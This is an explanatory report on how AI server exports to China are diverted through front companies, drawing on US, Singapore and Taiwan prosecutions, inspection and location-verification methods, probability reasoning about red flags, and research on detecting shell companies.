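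According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English, who ran a distributor in Georgia, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, purportedly for a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened export requirements. The supplier was a Californian hardware company. CRN matched a model number in the court papers and reported that the company was probably Supermicro. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of wrongdoing in this case.

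English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. While arranging a compliance review by email, he asked the supplier to add Kelly and Zheng, whose Hong Kong company supposedly sold fitness electronics, to the thread. On 26 January the supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. It also pointed out that US companies may not sell to businesses headquartered in China.

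The chip maker, probably Nvidia, then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. After its staff raised suspicions, the supplier put the order on hold and refunded the payment. CRN reports that this order was for 232 servers worth $61.8 million, which may be only part of the 750.

In April 2024 English tried again with a different Thai company and signed an End User Certification naming that company as the end user, but this deal failed too. CRN describes it as a request for 500 H100 chips, while the Department of Justice describes it as an order for 500 servers, which could hold eight times as many chips.

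The certificates named companies in Thailand, and an attempt to verify one of them helped stop the first order. By then, the supplier had held the certification for about three months and accepted $20 million. It could have asked at the start for a signature from the Thai company and a call with someone who worked there. The April certificate deserved more suspicion because English had replaced an end user that the chip maker could not verify.

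The suppliers could not see the most damaging evidence, messages that prosecutors say came from a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023 Kelly passed on a request for details of English's company, customers and revenue, and English answered, "I fake these weeks ago". English also wrote that he wanted a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, which fits the prosecutors' account less well. Investigators found the messages on a phone that border officers took from Kelly at Newark airport in February 2026, two years after the orders failed.

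Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence works, since the three never received its chips. That is a fair claim about these orders, but the case doesn't show how many false certificates get through. BIS also received an anonymous tip about English's company in early 2024, with screenshots of the emails.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported in May that Zheng was being held without bail and that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment.

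### The Singapore prosecution

Prosecutors in Singapore are pursuing a case about servers that the buyers did receive. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, who were executives at the Singaporean technology business Aperia group, and Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The case is separate from Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed.

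Wei and Woon allegedly promised Dell and Supermicro in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. Prosecutors have since added charges about the end user's identity. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user.

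Li's alleged story was more elaborate. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that he is accused of telling Supermicro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, which would hold the servers and lease them to other businesses. Leasing would explain why a company with no evident use for AI servers wanted them. Supermicro could have tested this story by asking who would lease the servers and where they would run. Calling Luxuriate Your Life to confirm Li's job might have been less useful, since he allegedly controlled the company.

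In March 2025 prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million, according to The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). They charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026, and three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life in July. Wei now faces 11 charges, including one alleging that he used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house. According to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), his lawyers said that he and the Aperia companies would contest all the charges. The lawyers described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with several countries' rules at a time of "regulatory flux".

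Prosecutors charged the newest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. He faces one charge for each transaction. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and the courts have not yet decided whether any of the statements were false.

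### What a signed statement is worth

The main Singapore charges are for fraud by false representation, so they depend on whether the defendants lied to their suppliers. Prosecutors do not have to show that a server reached China, which would be difficult. The investigation began with a tip that servers were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown final destination. Prosecutors would have much less to charge without a declaration about the end user.

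A signature also ties a claim to a person and a date. English signed both of his certificates, so it would be hard for him to claim that someone else chose the end user. Hsu, who pleaded guilty in the Hao Global case, had also named false end users to Lenovo.

Vague wording also makes a statement weaker evidence. A prosecutor can try to prove that Aperia was not the end user, but could hardly disprove a stated use of "AI research". A promise about the future is harder to use as evidence than a claim about the present, because a buyer that honestly meant to keep its servers but sold them a year later broke its promise without having lied when it signed. A promise to notify the seller before moving any server helps, because a buyer that moves one without notice has broken that promise whatever it originally intended.

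An end-use statement also gives the seller some protection because it records what the buyer said, but under the knowledge standard, other warning signs still count even if the buyer has signed one.

An end-use statement can't show where the chips are, so someone has to find the servers and count them. In December 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

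## Confirming delivery, installation and inspection

A seller can count servers more easily after a sale if it found out beforehand where they would be. It can learn much of this by asking who will install the machines, who will repair them and which loading dock should receive them. These are routine questions that a buyer planning to use the servers can usually answer, but a front company has reasons to avoid them.

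### Refusing installation, training or maintenance

Once an AI server is in its rack, technicians update its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and run it under heavy load for hours or days to expose faulty parts. Many buyers pay the supplier to do this. A company setting up its first cluster usually wants staff training too.

The servers also need repairs. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips and their memory interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s about 200 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a buyer with 500 eight-chip servers would have almost one fault a day. Many faults need only a restart, but a replacement chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a warranty is valuable to anyone who will run the machines.

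A front company gets much less from installation, warranty and support services. An installer sent to its address might find no racks, and a warranty is of little use if the servers have been diverted to Shenzhen. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Circlo said the company provides no service or support for diverted systems.

BIS lists declined installation, training and maintenance as one red flag, but they deserve different weight. A buyer that turns down paid installation may only be saving money. Declining installation that the price already includes is stranger, and giving up a warranty is stranger still, because an honest buyer gains nothing by doing so. The seller should also ask questions if a buyer keeps the warranty but wants every spare part sent to an office.

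### Testing the buyer's reasons

Large cloud companies often decline the seller's installation service because they employ people to do it. They still tend to want replacement parts under warranty, and they can say which clusters their engineers have built. If a six-person company says it has an in-house installation team, the seller should ask who is on it.

Some banks, defence contractors and government laboratories bar outside engineers from their data halls for security reasons, and some will not return failed drives because the drives hold confidential data. A real security rule normally exists in writing, predates the order and applies to other suppliers too. It also leaves room for compromises, such as letting an engineer in before the buyer loads any data, accepting an engineer with a security clearance, or buying a warranty that lets the buyer keep failed drives.

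If a contractor or the data center's technicians will install the servers for the buyer, the seller can ask them when they expect the servers to arrive and how many they will install.

If the seller's engineers can't enter the data center, the seller can ask for other evidence that the servers arrived, such as a list of serial numbers signed by the data center's operator. A security rule might explain why a buyer refuses a visit, but it would rarely explain why the buyer also refuses to let the operator confirm delivery.

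### Delivery addresses

A missing delivery or installation address is a red flag. If both are given, they can differ for legitimate reasons. For example, a buyer may send servers to a specialist that assembles and tests complete racks before they go to the data center. In that case, the seller should find out who will move the racks and when, and ask the data center to confirm that they arrived.

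If the documents give a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination, a clerk may have copied the shipping address into the wrong box, or the buyer may be storing the servers until its data hall is ready. In either case, the buyer can correct the document and name the hall, and the forwarder can say where the buyer has booked the servers to go next.

A late change of delivery site can invalidate checks the seller has already made. Suppose a seller confirms the power and space at a data center in Warsaw, and a week before shipping the buyer redirects the crates to a warehouse near the airport. The seller has then checked a building that the servers may never enter. In 2023, the US Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments listed last-minute changes to shipping instructions that do not fit the customer's history among the warning signs of evasion of the controls on Russia.

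Data centers sometimes open late, so the buyer may have a good explanation. The seller should ask the original operator whether it was expecting the servers and why they are no longer coming. The seller should then check the new site as it checked the old one. If the new site is in a different country, the seller should also reassess whether the sale needs a licence.

The terms of delivery affect how much of the delivery the seller can verify. If the buyer's own forwarder collects the crates at the factory, the seller can document only the pickup. If the seller arranges transport to the data center, its carrier gets a signature at the loading dock. Some honest buyers prefer their own forwarder because it is cheaper, but they can still ask it to share the delivery record.

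### What each check can show

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installation by the supplier | Working servers with known serial numbers in a known hall | The buyer can move them afterwards |
| Site visit by the seller | The building, its power supply, the machines and the people who run them | The buyer usually has notice, and sales staff may not want to find a problem |
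| Independent auditor | The same, from someone who earns nothing from the sale | The auditor may depend on whoever arranged the visit |
| BIS end-use check | Whether officials could find the goods and confirm their use | BIS has few officers abroad and needs the host government's cooperation |
| Support and software records | Whether the machines are running and needing repairs over months | Some honest buyers do their own repairs and keep their networks offline |
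| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is, as often as someone asks | The chip must be switched on and connected |

Installation by the supplier gives the best initial evidence because its engineers handle every machine and see it run. The other checks matter more over time.

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. It examines the buyer in a pre-licence check before deciding on a licence, and looks for the goods in a post-shipment verification after delivery. Officers based at US embassies do many of these checks, including some visits to companies that didn't need a licence for their purchase. A later section covers US officials' visits to Megaspeed.

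A seller cannot require BIS to check a buyer, but it can report its concerns to BIS and ask the buyer whether BIS has visited. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. A completed check is better evidence than a signed statement, but it shows only what BIS found on the day of the visit.

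Support records cover a longer period. A supplier can see which serial numbers its customers ask about, where it sends spare parts, and sometimes where a server connects from when it downloads an update. If a buyer of 500 servers has made no warranty claim in six months, the supplier should ask how the buyer handles repairs. The buyer may have its own stock of parts, or the servers may not have power yet.

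A request for help can reveal diversion, for example if an error log comes from a network in China. The supplier then has to be careful how it responds, because the EAR's ban on proceeding with a transaction after a known violation covers servicing the goods.

### Location verification

Some newer methods use the chip itself to show roughly where it is. In one design, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so:

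greatest possible distance in km = reply time in milliseconds × 100

If a computer in Singapore gets a valid reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is not in China, provided that the key has not left the chip. Network congestion can delay a reply even from a nearby chip, so a slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is in China.

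The method gives a rough location. The area within 400 km of Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia. The method cannot show who is using the chip over the internet, and a chip in storage or on an isolated network doesn't reply.

BIS did not include location verification in its 2025 guidance for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved from its authorised location. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, but it often adds such measures to its annual defence bill, so a seller should check the Act's current status.

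In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including where they are. Customers choose whether to install it, so a seller that wants this evidence has to make installation a condition of the sale and agree who will see the results. Some honest buyers will object to sending a supplier data from their machines, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the buyer is a front company.

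### The Supermicro-linked prosecution

In the largest US chip-diversion case, the defendants allegedly tried to defeat inspections. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, which a court unsealed on 19 March 2026. Liaw co-founded a US server maker and sat on its board, Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. The indictment does not name the server maker, but Supermicro, which is not a defendant, confirmed that all three men were associated with it.

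Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The server maker often assembled the machines in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. On this account, the servers did reach the declared buyer first, so a delivery receipt would not have revealed the diversion.

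The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It puts a value on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China, which would be nearly 1,300 servers at $400,000 each. News reports often describe all the servers Company-1 bought as diverted, but the $2.5 billion figure is the value of its purchases.

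As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

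Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already gone when Supermicro, the server maker, carried out an audit in August 2025. They say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some summaries of US chip cases mention an inspection of 2,107 servers without naming the case. EconoTimes, drawing on the court records, attributes that figure to the count Supermicro's compliance team recorded in this audit.

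Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to verify the shipments. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas with the manufacturer's labels, serial numbers and boxes, according to the Justice Department. EconoTimes reports that Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

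Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be when it was publicly filed. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

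Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, said in October that the court had moved his trial from November to March 2027, but EconoTimes gave his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang was still a fugitive on 8 December 2026, when prosecutors added the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao to the case, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun has pleaded guilty, but the accusations against the others remain unproved.

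Supermicro's independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate the alleged smuggling. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investigators found no evidence that management knew of it. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who bought restricted products, so they did not examine every such sale.

In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, allegedly entered China. If the other 56 had stayed with the buyer, a visitor who looked at a few of them would have found nothing wrong.

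### Making an inspection harder to defeat

An inspector can expose a replica server by trying to switch it on. A working server's management software reports the serial numbers of the machine and its chips, and recent Nvidia data center chips can also prove their identity with a digital certificate that traces back to Nvidia. These checks provide much stronger evidence than a label on a box. The inspector should run them from their own laptop and compare the results with the manufacturer's shipping records.

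Testing every machine in a large order takes a long time, but a small random sample can reveal a large shortage:

chance of missing every dummy = (1 − share that are dummies) ^ number tested

If a tenth of the machines are dummies, an inspector who tests 30 has about a 4 percent chance of missing them all. If half are dummies, testing 10 reduces that chance to about 0.1 percent. The inspector has to choose which machines to test, because a host who chooses can pick real ones. Testing a sample won't reveal missing servers, so the inspector also needs a full count.

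Boxed servers need the same test. Even a small warehouse has enough power to run a few servers at a time, so an inspector can open some crates and test the servers inside. If a buyer worries about damage or dust, the supplier can send an engineer to unpack and repack the machines.

The inspector should also ask why the servers are in boxes. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a buyer with 2,107 idle eight-chip servers forgoes about $1.2 million a day in rental income. A buyer might accept that for a few weeks while it waits for a grid connection. The buyer would need a much better explanation if a second inspector found the machines still in storage four months later.

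Repeat visits help most when each inspector has the photographs and serial numbers from the previous visit. The second inspector can then test different machines, look for signs of use and ask about any that have moved. Without those records, a buyer could show the same props twice, as Company-1 allegedly did.

Short notice gives a buyer less time to prepare for an inspection. BIS often cannot surprise a buyer abroad because it has to arrange the visit with the host government. A seller can secure short notice by writing a right to inspect into the contract, for example with one working day's warning for as long as the warranty lasts. If a secure site needs longer to clear a visitor, the seller can wait until the inspector arrives to say which machines will be checked.

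Compliance staff or outside directors should appoint the auditor and arrange access with the buyer, because sales staff may earn commission on the next order. Auditors should pay for their own travel and lodging. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment in the Supermicro case, one auditor was away staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Auditors should also confirm the identity of anyone who answers questions for the buyer, for instance by calling that person's employer.

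Some of the best evidence is in records that the buyer doesn't control. At full load, 2,107 eight-chip H100 servers would draw about 21 megawatts, which would be obvious from the electricity company's meter. A landlord can say whether a lease is genuine and how much space it covers. The data center's entry logs show who brought equipment in or took it out, and the forwarder should have a record of any onward shipment. Customs officials may also hold an export declaration for that shipment, although a false description of the goods could make the declaration hard to find. The seller can get many of these records only with the buyer's consent, so it should ask for consent before shipping the servers.

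## Weighing several red flags together

No single trait identifies a front, because honest buyers can have any of them. An honest buyer may be a new cloud company, a small firm that uses its lawyer's address, or a company still building its data center. Some fronts also lack the obvious traits. Hao Global, for example, was nearly eight years old when the chip controls began. A seller therefore has to weigh several traits together. How suspicious it should be depends on how rare fronts are and how much more often each trait occurs among fronts than among honest buyers.

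### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The base rate is the share of new buyers that are fronts. Before a seller knows anything about a particular buyer, the base rate is the seller's best estimate of the chance that the buyer is a front.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a trait should change that estimate:

likelihood ratio = share of fronts with the trait ÷ share of honest buyers with the trait

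If 60 percent of fronts and 30 percent of honest buyers have a thin website, fronts are twice as likely to have one, so the ratio is 2. If 90 percent of both groups have one, the ratio is 1 and the seller learns nothing from a thin website, even though almost every front has one.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the number of fronts with the number of honest buyers. A base rate of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98. For each trait the buyer has, the seller multiplies the first number by that trait's likelihood ratio. The probability that the buyer is a front is then the first number divided by the sum of the two.

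### A worked example

Suppose 2 percent of new buyers are fronts, recent incorporation and a shared address are each twice as common among fronts as among honest buyers, and failure to show any data center is 18 times as common. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements for AI-chip buyers.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of a front |
|---|---|---|---|
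| None | | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| Recent incorporation | 2 | 4 to 98 | 3.9% |
| Shared address | 2 | 8 to 98 | 7.5% |
| No data center | 18 | 144 to 98 | 60% |

Given only the two flags from the company register, the buyer is still more than 90 percent likely to be honest. The missing data center matters far more, because nearly all honest buyers could show one.

Good evidence can also clear a buyer. Suppose 90 percent of fronts and 5 percent of honest buyers fail to show a data center, which gives the ratio of 18. Then 10 percent of fronts and 95 percent of honest buyers show one, a ratio of about 0.1. A buyer with both register flags and a confirmed data center has less than a 1 percent chance of being a front, lower than the base rate.

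The chance that a buyer is a front also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all buyers that are fronts. With the same three flags, the chance is 13 percent if the base rate is 0.2 percent and 89 percent if it is 10 percent.

Nobody knows the base rate of front companies among AI chip buyers. Government checks on other exports give a rough comparison. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 end-use checks relating to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Inspectors rated 38 of them unfavourable, about 6 percent, and could not complete another 94. In the State Department's programme for defence exports, less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.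 Officials choose many of these cases because they look risky, so the share of fronts among ordinary new buyers is probably lower.

### When two flags count as one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traits are independent within each group. Among honest buyers, for instance, new companies must be no more likely than old ones to share an address.

These two flags are probably not independent, because a formation agent that sets up hundreds of companies a year at its own address produces companies that are both new and at a shared address. Once the seller knows that a buyer uses such an agent, the buyer's age adds little information. If the two flags count as one, with a ratio of 2, the odds after all three checks are 72 to 98, and the chance of a front is 42 percent instead of 60. If the flags overlap only partly, the chance is between those two figures.

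The error grows with a longer checklist. An honest start-up is likely to have a recent incorporation date, a thin website, few staff, little paid-up capital and no AI chip purchases before October 2022. If a seller gave each of these five signs a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them, it would put the chance of a front at 40 percent, even though it had learned only that the company was new.

Before counting two flags separately, the seller should ask whether one ordinary fact would explain both. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, groups company risk indicators into register details, financial information, and ownership and management, and recommends comparing several sources. Evidence from a company register, a bank and an electricity supplier is more independent than three entries in the same register. Three documents from the buyer are not independent, because one dishonest person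 could have forged them all.

### What a paper-only rule would do to 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 companies apply to buy AI servers, and 20 of them are fronts. To match the ratios in the example, assume that 80 percent of fronts and 40 percent of honest companies are new, and that 50 percent of fronts and 25 percent of honest companies share an address.

| Companies stopped | Fronts | Honest companies | Share that are fronts |
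|---|---|---|---|
| New and at a shared address, if the flags are independent | 8 | 98 | 7.5% |
| The same two flags, if every company at a shared address is also new | 10 | 245 | 3.9% |
| Both flags and no data center, if the flags are independent | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| No data center, whatever the register shows | 18 | 49 | 27% |

If the flags are independent, a rule that rejects every company with both register flags stops 98 honest firms and only 8 fronts. The other 12 fronts get through because they are older or have an address of their own. If the flags overlap completely, the rule stops 245 honest firms, a quarter of all the honest applicants.

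Asking only the flagged companies about their data centers avoids stopping most of the honest ones, but misses the 12 fronts with cleaner paperwork. Asking all 1,000 applicants catches 18 fronts and stops half as many honest firms as the paper-only rule does when the flags are independent. Asking everyone takes more work, but BIS already advises this check for new customers.

Many of the 49 honest firms would have an explanation, such as a building still under construction. OpenCorporates' *How bulk registry data uncovers corporate fraud* (2025) recommends checking other evidence, such as licences and tax filings, when companies share an address.

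### How costly each trait is to fake

A red flag's likelihood ratio is more likely to stay high if front companies cannot cheaply avoid the flag. This table ranks evidence of a genuine business roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake.

| Evidence | What a front needs | What can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Website | A day's work | Claims that do not match the register |
| Signed end-use statement | A signature, at the risk of a fraud charge | A call to the named end user |
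| Local address and director | A formation firm's fee | Other companies with the same address or director |
| Aged company | The price of a shelf company | The date of the last change of control |
| Trading history | Forged accounts, or years of real trade | The bank, the auditor or past customers |
| Data center lease | A forgery, or a deposit and some rent | The data center's operator |
| Powered hall | Rent for a large supply of electricity | A count of the servers after delivery |
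| Hall with running servers | The servers themselves | Checks on who uses them remotely |

Faking a company identity can take little effort. *ReDence* (2026), a paper on software that detects scams, examines an investment scam website whose operators claimed a British company registration. They had copied the number of an unrelated company registered for mail-order and internet retail. Anyone could have exposed the false claim with a free search of the British register.

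Most of the disguises in the table are cheap compared with the profit from diversion. An order the size of the Prague company's would earn smugglers $12 million to $24 million before expenses at the markups smuggled servers can fetch. That would easily cover a shelf company, a convincing website and several months' rent on a data hall.

A server running in Prague is strong evidence against smuggling, because the same machine can't be for sale in Shenzhen. It is much weaker evidence against someone secretly using the server remotely.

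### Why published lists lose force

People who set up fronts can also read BIS's list of red flags, and are likely to start with the ones that are cheapest to avoid. In the example, 80 percent of fronts and 40 percent of honest buyers were new companies. If fronts bought older companies until only 40 percent of fronts were new, the likelihood ratio of 2 would fall to 1 and the flag would be useless. If only 20 percent were new, the ratio would be 0.5, and a new company would be less likely than average to be a front. A seller still using the old ratio would be too suspicious of new companies and would miss more of the fronts that use older ones.

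Companies committing tax fraud in Ecuador responded to a published rule in a similar way. *Ghosting the tax authority* examines companies that claim false costs by reporting purchases from "ghost" firms. The false purchases cluster just below $5,000, the amount at which companies must pay through the formal financial system. Nobody has measured how chip fronts responded to BIS's 2025 list. Janford reportedly tried to add "AI" to its name in the same month as the list, but nothing shows that the two were connected.

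Publishing a list still helps, because it tells sellers which warning signs to look for. It may also push front companies towards more expensive disguises. Sellers can make it harder for these companies to prepare by varying the details of their checks, such as which engineer they ask to speak to or which servers they test.

### Research on detecting shell companies

No published study appears to have tested a detection model on AI-chip buyers. The closest research covers nominee directors, money laundering, tax fraud and public contracts. Its error rates do not transfer to chip sales, but they show how well these methods can work.

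*Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen, 2021) uses the kind of evidence a seller would find in a company register. Supplying nominee directors without a licence is illegal in the Netherlands. The researchers started with 1.9 million companies, picked out the 36,543 directors who held at least three posts, and compared them with 909 licensed providers on 48 measures, including how many companies shared an address and where the owners were. Their model flagged 2,944 unlicensed directors. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand, judged only 11 to be at high risk of operating illegally, and could not settle roughly a fifth of the cases.

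The model was still useful. The researchers estimated that about 1 percent of the unlicensed directors were illegal providers, so checking the flagged group was more than ten times as productive as checking directors at random. They set the model to favour false alarms over missed cases because they wanted to estimate the size of the illegal industry. A second model flagged another 3,677 directors, but only one in a sample of 100 was high risk, which suggests that the first model had found most of the cases.

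A high accuracy figure can make it easy to overlook that the companies being sought are very rare. *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021) scored 3,064,089 companies in nine European countries on how complex their ownership was for their size and industry, how many links they had to high-risk countries, and whether trusts or similar arrangements hid their owners. One of the paper's simpler models, which also used each company's country and industry, caught 83 percent of sanctioned companies and correctly cleared 87 percent of the others. In the test, 87 percent of the companies it flagged were on a sanctions list.

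That test used equal numbers of sanctioned and other companies, but only 117 companies in the full data were under sanctions. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 390,000 companies to catch 97 of the 117, so about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. The researchers also resampled the 117 to create ten times as many sanctioned examples. If copies of one company fell into both the training and test data, the model's true accuracy would be lower than reported. The same method, used without copying on 2,677 companies with enforcement records, caught 68 percent of them and correctly cleared 73 percent of companies without such records.

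Data on who trades with whom can add to the register. *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers* (Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas, 2025) used data on 2.3 million Mexican public contracts and 1,673 suppliers that the authorities had sanctioned, many of them for invoicing work that never took place. The best model did 2.3 times better than random guessing on average. A supplier's position in the network of contracts was more informative than traditional red flags such as a single bidder. If 2 percent of chip buyers were front companies and sellers achieved the same improvement, more than 95 percent of the buyers they flagged would still be honest.

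Researchers can also look for unusual trade even when they have no known offenders to learn from. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) groups normal patterns in United Nations trade records and flags exports that depart from them. Investigators can use this method to decide where to look, but an unusual export may be lawful, and public trade records contain errors and gaps.

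Results look better when officials inspect only the highest-ranked cases. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) describes using tax returns to find firms that existed only on paper. The researchers expected at least 75 percent of the 400 most suspicious firms to be bogus. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later field trial in an Indian state. The model identified non-existent firms accurately, but the inspections it prompted did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The researchers attributed this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures.

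Experienced staff can also outperform a formula. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Senegal in which inspectors chose half of a year's tax audits and a transparent risk score chose the rest. The score's audits detected 89 percent less evasion. Officials were also less likely to carry out those audits, but the researchers attribute the result partly to the inspectors' expertise. A chip seller should therefore be wary of letting a checklist score overrule an experienced compliance officer.

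### Learning only from fronts that were caught

Prosecuted cases can show the traits of chip fronts, but there are few of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 65 people and companies convicted of export violations in fiscal 2025, in cases involving goods as varied as firearms, aircraft parts and chemicals. The prosecuted chip fronts may also be the careless ones. If better-run fronts have real offices and plausible accounts, a profile based on court papers will miss them.

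If officials mostly inspect young companies, most of the fronts they catch will be young, and age will look like a better clue than it is. The Inspector General found that BIS staff chose high-risk shipments inconsistently. One staff member searched transactions up to a year old, another went back five years, and none prepared a risk assessment.

Court papers also lack a comparison group. They can show how many fronts had a shared address, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing what fraction of honest buyers have one. Delhi's tax records had the same gap, because officials recorded the firms they cancelled but not those they inspected and found genuine. The survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a Chilean study of false invoices that covered 582,161 firms, only 1,692 of which were labelled fraudulent or honest.

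A model can reproduce past enforcement decisions very well and still miss the real offenders. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, is to find which of 308 couriers steal orders, when the company has warned all of them but removed none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a model using the company's earlier removals and confirmed thefts as examples of thieves. The model scored 0.932 at distinguishing those couriers from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But after adding cost thresholds and other rules, Astra acted against only one courier, who was not among the 78 it was meant to catch. The task's instructions had recommended those examples, so the failure was not purely due to Astra's own choice.

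Officials could reduce the problem by inspecting some buyers at random, including ones with no red flags, and recording every result. A large seller can similarly run its full set of checks on a random sample of new customers. It should keep the results for honest buyers too, because without them it cannot tell whether a flag helps distinguish front companies from honest buyers.

### Nationality and country as proxies

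A director's Chinese name or nationality is weak evidence of a front company, although most diverted chips go to China. Even if a nationality were twice as common among fronts as among legitimate buyers, it would raise a 2 percent chance that a buyer is a front to only about 4 percent. Fronts could easily avoid the flag by recruiting someone else as director, and several defendants in the US chip cases are American. Treating name or nationality as a red flag would also be unfair to the many honest people who share that background, and in the United States refusing a contract because of someone's race or ancestry can be illegal.

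Country data can also mislead a model. Jofre and colleagues found that 51 percent of the British companies in their data had an owner with an enforcement record, compared with about 3 percent or less in every other country. They suggest that better database coverage of Britain explains part of the gap. A model trained on those records could learn to treat British companies as suspicious because the database covers them better. They also warn that official lists of high-risk countries have political and methodological biases, and that poor evidence can lead banks to drop customers from whole countries or industries.

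A seller cannot ignore country altogether, because whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains, on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A seller that asks about either is checking a legal requirement rather than treating country as a sign of dishonesty.

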